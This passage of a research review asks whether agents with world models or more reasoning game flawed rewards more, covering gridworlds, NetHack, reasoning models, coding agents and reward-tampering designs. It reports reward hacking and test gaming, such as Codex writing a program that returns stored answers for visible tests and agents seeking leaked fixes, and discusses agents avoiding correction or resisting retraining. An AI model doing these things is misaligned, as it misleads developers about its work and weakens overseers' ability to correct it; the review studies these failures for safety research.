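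A pit normally carries a 10-point penalty. Jueng changed this penalty to a reward and compared two methods. Q-learning learned from 600 episodes of trial and error. Value iteration calculated the best policy from the exact rules of the grid, so it planned with a perfect model rather than a learned one.

| Reward for entering a pit | Value of going to a pit | Value of going to the goal | Planner | Q-learning (10 runs) |
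|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | Goal | Pit in all 10 |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | Pit | Pit in all 10 |

With a pit reward of +5, Q-learning learned to enter the pit, even though going to the goal would have earned more under the written reward. The pit was close and ended the episode, so the agent rarely reached the goal and learned little about its value. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and warns against describing it as reward hacking, because the agent did badly even on the reward as written. The pit becomes the best choice under that reward when its value exceeds 7.77, and at +20 both methods chose it.

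The planner therefore avoided a loophole that gave less reward than the intended behaviour and took one that gave more. This helps when designers have made a small mistake but does harm when they have made a large one. It also requires the planner to search far enough ahead. With a search of only five steps and no value function, a planner would reach the pit but not the goal in its search, so it would go to the pit even at +5.

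The Minecraft glitch fits this pattern because the item it yields is useless for making better tools, so the agent gets one reward but misses larger ones later. A version of the agent that had first imitated only the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that often reaches the later rewards learns that the glitch blocks them. An agent with foresight might reach the same conclusion sooner if its model correctly predicted that the item was useless.

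### Turner's argument about rewards never received

AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives a reason to doubt that agents will pursue rewards they have never received. In the model-free methods he analyses in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. He imagines a person pressing a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the agent to bin the rubbish. If the agent has never pressed the button itself, no update has favoured pressing it, even if the agent has learned what the button does.

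Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He illustrates what the theorems imply with value iteration, which Jueng used as a planner. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, value iteration would pass that value back from state to state until it reached the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get the drug.

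That illustration counts against the argument when an agent has a world model. Value iteration passes values back through a description of the environment, so an agent with a good enough model doesn't have to try the drug first. In a note added in September 2023, Turner said that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay says that its main lessons probably apply more widely, but that an agent's design will substantially affect what it learns to value.

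A later online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, offers several counterexamples. One is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This selects for reward directly, even if training never reinforced a similar answer. Another is AlphaZero, whose search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. A third compares a person with a mouse that learns only from reward. A person who hears that some cheese has been moved can go straight to the new place, while the mouse has to visit the old place and find nothing there.

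The discussion also challenges the distinction between model-free and model-based agents. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever sometimes changes. A simple network trained with REINFORCE keeps choosing the old lever until further training changes its weights. A recurrent network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch after about five failures, with no further change to its weights. Model-free training has then produced a network that behaves as if it had a model of the levers. Such an implicit world model might also allow foresight.

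Much of this disagreement depends on what the search maximises. A planner that applies a written reward function to predicted states can find a reward that the agent has never received, and Turner's argument does not rule this out. A planner that uses learned estimates of reward and value depends on past experience for both. If nothing in that experience suggests that the loophole yields high reward, the planner may overlook it, much as Turner's agent overlooks the button. His argument therefore applies to MuZero and Dreamer only to the extent that their estimates fail to generalise to the loophole.

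### More capable agents without world models

A world model might increase gaming simply by making an agent more capable. In an early study of how capability affects gaming, Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated settings: traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some settings, the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

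The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less intended reward. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was meant to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. In four of the nine cases, the intended reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

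The trend didn't always hold. In the Riverraid task with the survival reward, agents with larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the intended reward, except for those that exploited the bug.

Pan and colleagues used the model-free algorithms PPO, SAC and IMPALA, so none of their agents had a learned world model. Their results show that gaming can rise with capability even when an agent doesn't plan, but they can't show whether planning adds to the effect.

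A more elaborate hack occurred in NetHack, a text-based game set in a dungeon full of monsters. For *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of game messages. It preferred, for instance, a message about a staircase to one about solid stone. They used these preferences to train a reward model that encouraged progress. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels.

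The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on a task where earlier methods had often failed. But Dharna and colleagues recount that it spent its time on the first level hunting for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating the mould made the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted this as success.

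Although the hack took several steps, Dharna and colleagues describe no learned world model with which the agent could have planned them, only a learned reward model. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model's preferences led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. Better exploration can apparently uncover a long, obscure loophole without foresight. Even an agent with a world model would have needed some experience of hallucination before it could plan to use it.

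### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared equally skilled agents with and without a learned world model to see which game a flawed reward more. Clear cases of Dreamer, MuZero or similar agents gaming a real reward also seem scarce. The Doom controller in *World Models* (2018) exploited flaws in its learned model, which gained it nothing in the real game. PPO did collect a real reward by repeatedly approaching the cube inside a learned world model, but another method trained in the same model did not do this.

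The scarcity of reported gaming by agents with learned world models is weak evidence that they are safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. Those researchers therefore have little reason to look for gaming or report it.

The closest direct comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained physical robots. One arm had to move balls between two bins. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for placing it in the other. Two model-free agents, Rainbow and PPO, learned only to grasp a ball and drop it straight back. Dreamer learned the task, moving 2.5 balls a minute after eight hours. Dreamer also succeeded on a second arm, where Rainbow again only grasped and dropped.

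The model-free agents weren't earning much by grasping and dropping, because the penalty cancels the reward, although the behavior looks like gaming. Wu and colleagues suspect that these agents simply needed more experience. As with Jueng's +5 pit, the agent with foresight got past a poor local solution. In another task, where a wheeled robot had to drive to a fixed point, Dreamer and the model-free agent DrQ-v2 did perform about equally well, but the reward was based on the distance to the target, which left little room for gaming.

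A direct test would need a proxy reward that the agents receive and an intended reward that they don't. The boat race and the tomato garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* have both, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* recently used the same suite to train small language models by reinforcement learning. Researchers could give a model-based and a model-free agent the same observations, proxy reward and network size, then train each until it reached a set level of skill.

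Matching the agents on proxy reward alone could hide the effect. If honest play earns at most 10 points and the loophole earns 14, two agents that score 14 must both be gaming. It would be safer to match their skill on a version of the task without the loophole, then add the loophole. Matching on proxy reward is more informative where honest and gamed behaviour can earn similar scores. Pan and colleagues found such a case in traffic, where finer control over the car left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the intended reward.

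To isolate foresight, the experiment should also vary the loophole:

- **One that pays at every step**, which trial and error should find easily.
- **One that pays only after a long sequence**, with every transition present in the training data but never in the right order.
- **The same sequence with one transition missing from the data**, so that the model has no direct evidence of it.

Each version should run once with a written reward and once with a learned reward predictor. Researchers would record how many real attempts each agent made before it first used the loophole, and what reward the model-based agent had predicted for that attempt. If that agent predicted a high reward before its first success, that would be direct evidence of foresight.

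The experiment would need about 280 runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between gaming rates of 10 percent and 4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is feasible on small grids but not on robots. If the model-based agent used the long loophole much sooner, but lost that lead when one transition was missing, foresight would be the likely cause. If it gamed more in every version, including the one that gave reward at every step, the cause would more likely be something else, perhaps how it explores.

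## Evidence from agents whose world model is implicit

A comparison between agents with and without a world model assumes that the model-free agent lacks one. But training may have produced predictive knowledge inside its network even though its designers didn't build a separate predictor. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned such an implicit world model.

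### How choices between goals reveal a world model

The theorem concerns agents that choose actions to reach a given goal. A goal can be a single state or a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70 percent of the time, and researchers want to work out that number from the robot's behaviour alone. They ask it to push the door ten times, with the door closing again after each push, and give it a choice of two goals. The first is met if the door opens at most k times, and the second if it opens more than k times. The robot must choose with its first move, turning left for the first goal or right for the second.

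| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when k reaches 7, the median number of openings in ten pushes. The researchers can therefore estimate the probability of an opening as 7/10 without looking inside the robot. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

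Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate, δ. An agent with a δ of 0.5 must achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every goal. The robot could then choose either way when k is 6 or 7, because the worse goal still has more than half the chance of the better one. It would have to choose correctly when k is 5 or 8, which puts the probability between about 0.6 and 0.8.

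In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, the estimate satisfies

error ≤ √[2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

The door test has a depth of 21, counting one sub-goal for the first move and two for each push. The table gives the largest possible error for a transition that happens half the time.

| Goal depth (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
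|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very deep goals must still contain an accurate model.

The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. If the agent acts at random, δ has to be below 0.5, and the recovered model is less accurate. The paper also proves the result for less general agents. In the door test, the two goals together cover all 1,024 possible orders of openings and failures. The newer proof needs only goals with a width of two, which combine far fewer alternatives.

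Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent gained experience, it could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. At every depth, the agent failed completely on some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked because the agent did well on average.

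### Short-sighted agents, specialists and rare bugs

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough transition model from the choices of such an agent. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A short-sighted agent can therefore exploit a reward given at every step even if it has not learned a world model.

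The theorem also doesn't cover agents that learn only one task. The CoastRunners agent had one objective, and a habit of circling the lagoon was enough to score well on it. The model-free agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* also learned one task at a time. Researchers could still compare agents with and without a world model on small tasks like these, but they would have to check that the model-free agent hadn't formed one by itself.

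Even a very capable agent may not have learned about rare events. Suppose a glitch follows an action one time in a thousand. For an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the bound allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the glitch's actual probability, so the agent could treat the glitch as impossible. If the glitch happens every time, the bound is zero, but only because the theorem requires the agent to succeed at goals that involve the glitch. An agent that had never encountered the Riverraid bug would probably fail at those goals, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

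In *General agents contain world models*, a revised version of the paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) stress that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. The agent might not use it to plan. A general agent must therefore have much of the knowledge that foresight requires, but it may not use this knowledge to look for loopholes.

### Planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

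Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, can examine whether a model-free network uses its predictive knowledge. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, a model-free agent they trained on 250 million moves. The network has an internal memory laid out like the 8-by-8 board and updates it three times before each move. They count an agent as planning, even without a separate world model, if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the result influence what it does.

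They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out much of the answer.

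Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level it replaced a short route that was blocked with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues then changed the network's memory to represent a different plan, and could make the agent carry it out. This is evidence that the network uses its plans, which a probe alone can't provide because it can find information that a network stores but never uses.

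In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a similar Sokoban network. Some weights encode how each action changes a position on the board, which is part of a transition model. The network uses them to extend a planned route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over.

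These results come from one game, and the layout of the network's memory suits a game played on a grid. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the level. Still, the results show that model-free training can produce both a partial world model and a procedure that plans with it. According to earlier work cited by Bush and colleagues, DRC outperforms MuZero at Sokoban, so an explicit world model isn't always an advantage in planning.

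### Explicit against implicit

"Model-free" therefore describes an agent's design and gives little information about what the agent has learned. For agents capable enough to pursue many goals over long periods, the practical choice is between an explicit world model and an implicit one. Such an agent may still have the foresight to find an untried loophole without a separate predictor.

The two kinds of agent may still fail differently. Training adjusts DRC's internal predictions and its planning together, based on the reward it collects in the real game, so an internal error that regularly reduces that reward should shrink. DreamerV3's policy learns from imagined rewards that it may not receive in the real environment. An agent with an implicit model could therefore be less prone to model exploitation, at least while it keeps training in its real environment. Neither way of training would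 correct a flawed reward. No experiment on DRC has tested this, because the researchers rewarded the outcome they wanted, which was solving the puzzle.

### Reasoning models and the effect of deliberation

Language models usually have no separate world model either, but many now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning can include predictions about an action's consequences. Comparing models that reason more with models that reason less is therefore an indirect way to study whether deliberation increases gaming.

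*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* makes this comparison. In one of its eight settings, the model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. The scoring script checked only that every answer was present and had the right format, so the model could game it by inventing the missing summary. In another setting, the model could meet a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

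Gaming rose after reinforcement learning for reasoning in all four pairs of models. The smallest rise, 32 percent, was in a pair of open models whose earlier model had already learned from written examples of reasoning. The rise was at least 56 percent in the other three pairs.

The rise averaged 301 percent in coding and 43 percent in the other settings. Reasoning training relies heavily on coding problems, so the models may have learned to game tests because doing so earned reward. A general improvement in foresight would be more likely to raise gaming in every kind of task, though coding may offer more to exploit. The training also made the models more skilled, and some of the earlier ones made too little progress on the article task to have a chance to cheat.

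Comparing a single model at different levels of reasoning effort avoids some of these problems, because its training stays the same. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning budget was 2,480 tokens (word fragments) at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, so the effect is weak. It also varied by task, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales task, higher effort lowered the rate of gaming for the Claude models but raised it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

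The two Claude models could also answer without reasoning, and in that setting they gamed at their highest rate, or tied for it. If reasoning only helped a model find loopholes, the rate should have been lowest there. Reasoning may also let a model recognise that a shortcut is unwanted, so that a little reasoning reduces gaming while a lot raises it again. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two models.

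Telling the models not to use the particular exploit also reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales task, gaming fell almost to zero. The instruction didn't make the models better at predicting what would happen, so much of their gaming depended on what they thought was allowed.

### Thinking models that found a planted bonus sooner

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on the same prompts with the same reward model, but only one version wrote out its thoughts before responding. They then planted a loophole by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely".

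| Training step | Responses with "absolutely", non-thinking | Responses with "absolutely", thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model exploited the bonus much sooner, but by step 100 the two models exploited it almost equally. A developer who stopped training at step 70 would have concluded that thinking makes a model far more prone to gaming.

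Neither model had any information about the bonus before receiving one, so the thinking model couldn't have foreseen it. The experiment shows that thinking can speed up learning from a loophole that gives immediate reward, but it doesn't test whether thinking uncovers a loophole in advance.

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that the ordinary reward model might encourage. Training added 6.8 bullet points per response in the non-thinking model and 3.1 in the thinking one. Self-praise, such as calling a response comprehensive, rose by 11 percentage points in the non-thinking model and 22 in the thinking one. Closing lines meant to keep the user talking rose by 18 and 23 points, respectively. Response length increased by about the same amount in both. Which model games its reward more therefore depends on the habits measured.

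### More search in coding agents

Coding agents often write a program, test it and revise it many times. *SpecBench* measures how this search affects the program's quality. Each of its 30 tasks has visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that check whether the same features work together. It measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates.

For the widely used coding agents Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap increased in later search steps, and the worst cases often got worse too. A method that always kept the best program so far had a flatter typical gap, but it never disappeared.

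Search can select a hack over a genuine solution, as happened when Codex had to write a C compiler. During the search, Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised each visible test and returned a stored answer. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because only the visible score counted.

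The search made that choice by running every candidate on the visible tests and comparing real scores, so it didn't use a world model. Enough trial and selection can therefore find an elaborate hack without predicting its score, though foresight may have played a part when Codex wrote the program.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. That looks more like poor engineering than gaming. Poor engineering would also help explain why more capable language models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, even though nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests.

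### When more capable models game less

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested coding agents on 154 hard programming problems. The agents could see most of the test cases and could edit the file that ran them, so cheating was easy. Gaming generally fell as models solved more of the problems, most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers.

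A simple explanation is that a model that can solve a problem gains nothing by cheating, since an honest solution already passes every test. The agents' behaviour on nine faulty problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers, fits this explanation. Codex wrote the expected answers into its program in four of the nine, compared with 0.7 percent of the 145 sound problems. But the benchmark's difficulty was fixed, and Gabor and colleagues warn that better models may cheat on harder tasks instead.

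Research on newer models supports that warning. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave frontier coding models hard, unseen problems in an environment designed to prevent leaks. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched a project's history for the official fix, and some tried to recover deleted version-control data or searched the computer for a newer copy of the code. The study didn't include OpenAI's GPT models or the Qwen family.

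Skill also does less to prevent gaming when a shortcut can score higher than honest work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, including leaked data that could inflate a score. Rates of gaming ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents were above 50 percent. Reminding the agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

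*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports a drop in violations with GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1. These two models are unlikely to be worse than their predecessors at predicting consequences, so the drop probably has another cause, possibly a change in training.

### Separating foresight from incentives and skill

Reasoning training simultaneously teaches a model to deliberate, makes it better at the task and rewards any output that passes the check, including hacks. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models take shortcuts because, when only the final answer earns reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up. The paper suggests a controlled training experiment to test this. *Coding or Cheating?* similarly interprets its results as a habit that models learned in training environments that leaked answers and kept after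 the leaks were gone.

If that is right, gaming could rise after reasoning training without any improvement in foresight. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* could not determine how much of the gaming came from exploits rewarded in training and how much from the style of reasoning, because the frontier models' training data was unavailable. Varying the reasoning effort keeps training fixed, but a model that has learned to cheat may cheat more successfully when it has more time.

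None of these studies isolates the effect of a world model. A language model can predict consequences well without writing out its reasoning, or reason at length from poor predictions. Researchers could separate the two by giving a coding agent a tool that predicts the result of a command before the agent runs it. They could then measure how often the agent games its task with an accurate version of the tool, a deliberately inaccurate version and no tool, while keeping its training, instructions and reasoning budget the same. If the agent gamed more only when it had the accurate tool, that would be evidence that better predictions lead to more gaming.

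## Whether goals defined on a world model prevent reward tampering

Designers could also use an agent's world model to counter reward tampering, as when the gardening agent stepped into the bucket and every tomato looked watered. They could define the agent's goal on the state of the world as its model represents it, rather than train the agent to collect a reward signal. Faking the signal would then gain the agent nothing.

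### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and can rewrite everything the agent observes. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action with a program that controls how the box alters what the agent sees. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

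A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and that honest work in a world with the box earns r per step on average. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Honest work is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if a world without the box would always pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

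p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent has to be 67 percent sure that the box exists, or 91 percent sure if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be.

These idealised agents already predict the results of their actions, so they can predict that the box will work. A world model therefore doesn't prevent tampering by itself, and it helps the agent tamper if the agent maximises observed reward.

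Changing the goal doesn't always help either. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal written in terms of its observations would use the box to make itself observe success. An agent that tries to predict its observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment would avoid constant use of the box, because it can't learn much from a program it wrote itself.

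### A utility computed on the modelled world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) replied that the agent's goal should depend on what it believes about the world. The agent first learns a model from its actions and observations, then computes its utility, the score it tries to maximise, from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Any delusion that hid their real condition would make it harder for him to look after them.

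One of his examples has a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps each setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next setting, and it can overwrite its own observations of the switch. If it leaves its observations alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore doesn't overwrite them, whereas an agent that maximised a displayed score could fake a perfect one.

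The protection comes from the agent's need for information. Hibbard points out that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility gives it no reason either to avoid the delusion box or to use it. He supports the general claim with two worked examples instead of a proof.

A practical difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that they supply specifications for the agent to match against the model it learns. To reward an agent for keeping John Smith healthy, they might provide his name, address, photographs and a description of health. If nothing in the model fits, the agent has no usable goal and must fail or keep learning. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching methods exist and doesn't develop one.

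The model also has to be accurate in the respects that matter to the goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair, and points out that an inaccurate model leads to serious failures much simpler than tampering. A commenter on the forum post *Save the princess* objects that training selects models for predicting sensory inputs, which needn't make them good at predicting utility. A cleaning robot's model might predict every camera image correctly without recording whether there is dirt under the rug. A goal defined on that model couldn't distinguish a clean floor from one with dirt hidden under the rug.

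Whether a utility function defined on the modelled state rewards tampering also depends on which variables it uses. The number in the reward register is part of the world, so an accurate model may well include it. A utility function that referred to that number would still reward tampering.

### Rocks, diamonds and an editable reward

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering with the reward function itself. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step,

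reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings a and b are each either +1 or −1, and each flips when the agent steps on its tile in the grid. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so a should be +1 and b should be −1. Both start at the wrong value, and the agent can have them corrected by visiting the tile where the user stands.

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets a and b to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

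The remedy is current-reward optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. At each step, the agent judges all the futures it imagines by the reward function in force now, even if a plan would change that function. Let sₜ be the state at step t, θₜ the settings at that step, and k the present step. The two objectives are

standard: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

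current-reward: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on θ. Suppose rocks currently earn +1 and diamonds −1, and the agent considers flipping the diamond setting and then bringing in one rock and one diamond. Under the standard objective, the result earns 2 points a step. Under the current-reward objective, it earns 0, which is less than the 1 point for bringing in a rock alone, so the agent no longer gains by flipping the setting.

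This leaves open how the agent treats its own future behaviour. If the settings change, its later actions will follow the new reward function, and it may start removing the rocks it has just delivered. An agent that plans for this will try to prevent it by staying away from the user and the setting tiles while it gathers rocks, which protects a mistaken goal from correction. An agent designed to plan as if it would always follow its present goal has no reason to avoid the user, so its settings get corrected on the way and it then gathers diamonds.

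Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one design for every purpose. An agent that protects its reward function can guard it against accidents but may resist its users, while an agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts corrections but does nothing to prevent accidental damage. They suggest that ordinary learning algorithms may already differ in this way, since Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes while some variants of SARSA, a related model-free method, may plan for them.

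Waiting passively for corrections has a cost as well, because the agent can't prepare for them. Until someone corrects it, the agent in the grid will push rocks that it may later have to remove, and outside a grid some mistakes are permanent. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that do plan for updates:

| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive | Sets both settings to +1 and collects everything |
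| Current-reward, plans for changes | By today's settings, allowing for later changes in its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignores changes | By today's settings, as if they would never change its behaviour | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | By its best estimate of the intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the settings it would have had under a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

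The direct learner treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, so tampering with the corrections would only make its estimate worse. But the designers have to specify how corrections relate to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. The counterfactual agent avoids that problem but needs a good enough world model to predict what would have happened if it had behaved differently. Both agents also have a motive to gather information, which could lead them to interrogate the user by force.

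### What the guarantee assumes

Everitt and colleagues derive their results from diagrams whose arrows show which variables can influence which others. If no path of arrows runs from an action through the reward settings to the score the agent maximises, the agent has no incentive to change those settings. The missing arrows depend on three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can happen if it fails |
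|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent may change it to convince others that it will cooperate |
| State-based | The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward settings | The agent may change the settings because the reward function pays it to |
| Uninformative | The settings reveal nothing about how the world will develop | The agent may change them to learn something from the user's reaction |

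An agent that plans for changes to its goal needs all three, but one that ignores those changes needs only the first two, because it doesn't expect to observe its future settings and so can't plan to learn from them.

The assumptions could easily fail outside a gridworld. If a company published its trading agent's reward function, the function would no longer be private, and rivals could adjust their bids in response. The agent might then do better by its current reward function if it appeared to have a different goal. Everitt and colleagues expect some of the assumptions to hold only partly in many settings and suggest using them to judge individual cases.

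### Fake diamonds

Tampering with inputs leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

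Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent an agent from faking the reward function's inputs, because the current reward function would also count the fake inputs. An agent that shares a camera with the reward function loses information by covering the lens, which is some deterrent, but the deterrent disappears if they have separate cameras.

Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's solution of computing the reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of past observations and actions that it uses to predict what comes next. In a system like MuZero, this could be the network's internal state. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, the grid removes all the fakes, so real diamonds can come back into view. Training a model to predict future observations therefore favors keeping track of where the real diamonds are, and a reward function based on this part of the belief state won't count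 the fakes.

Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would show that progress. It would not do so if fake observations hid the progress permanently. Everitt and colleagues also note that a belief state can't contain information that the agent's history doesn't reveal. A belief-based reward can therefore work for hidden objects that may reappear, but it can't recover facts that leave no trace.

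Changes to the world model can also change which behaviour the reward function encourages. One version might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for this may try to stop people from retraining its world model. An agent that ignores it won't resist retraining, but the designers would have to update the reward function along with the model.

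Even with a fixed model, the reward function has to interpret the agent's belief state correctly. If it misreads some unusual belief state as meaning that there are five diamonds in the goal area, the agent can score well by getting into that state. This is also specification gaming, but the misread input is the agent's own representation. Everitt and colleagues think the problem is solvable in principle because an agent with no incentive to alter its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. This stability makes it possible to interpret the beliefs, but someone still has to work out how.

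None of these designs corrects a badly written reward. If the designers wanted diamonds but rewarded rocks and had no way to update the reward function, the agent would collect rocks even if it never tampered with its reward.

### Which agents can use the current reward

A planner with a written goal often works like the current-reward agent that ignores changes, since it applies its current goal to every state it predicts. DreamerV3 and MuZero don't have this protection, because their reward predictors learn from rewards the agent has received. If flipping the settings has raised those rewards, the predictors can learn to predict more reward after a flip, and the agent will then favour plans that include one.

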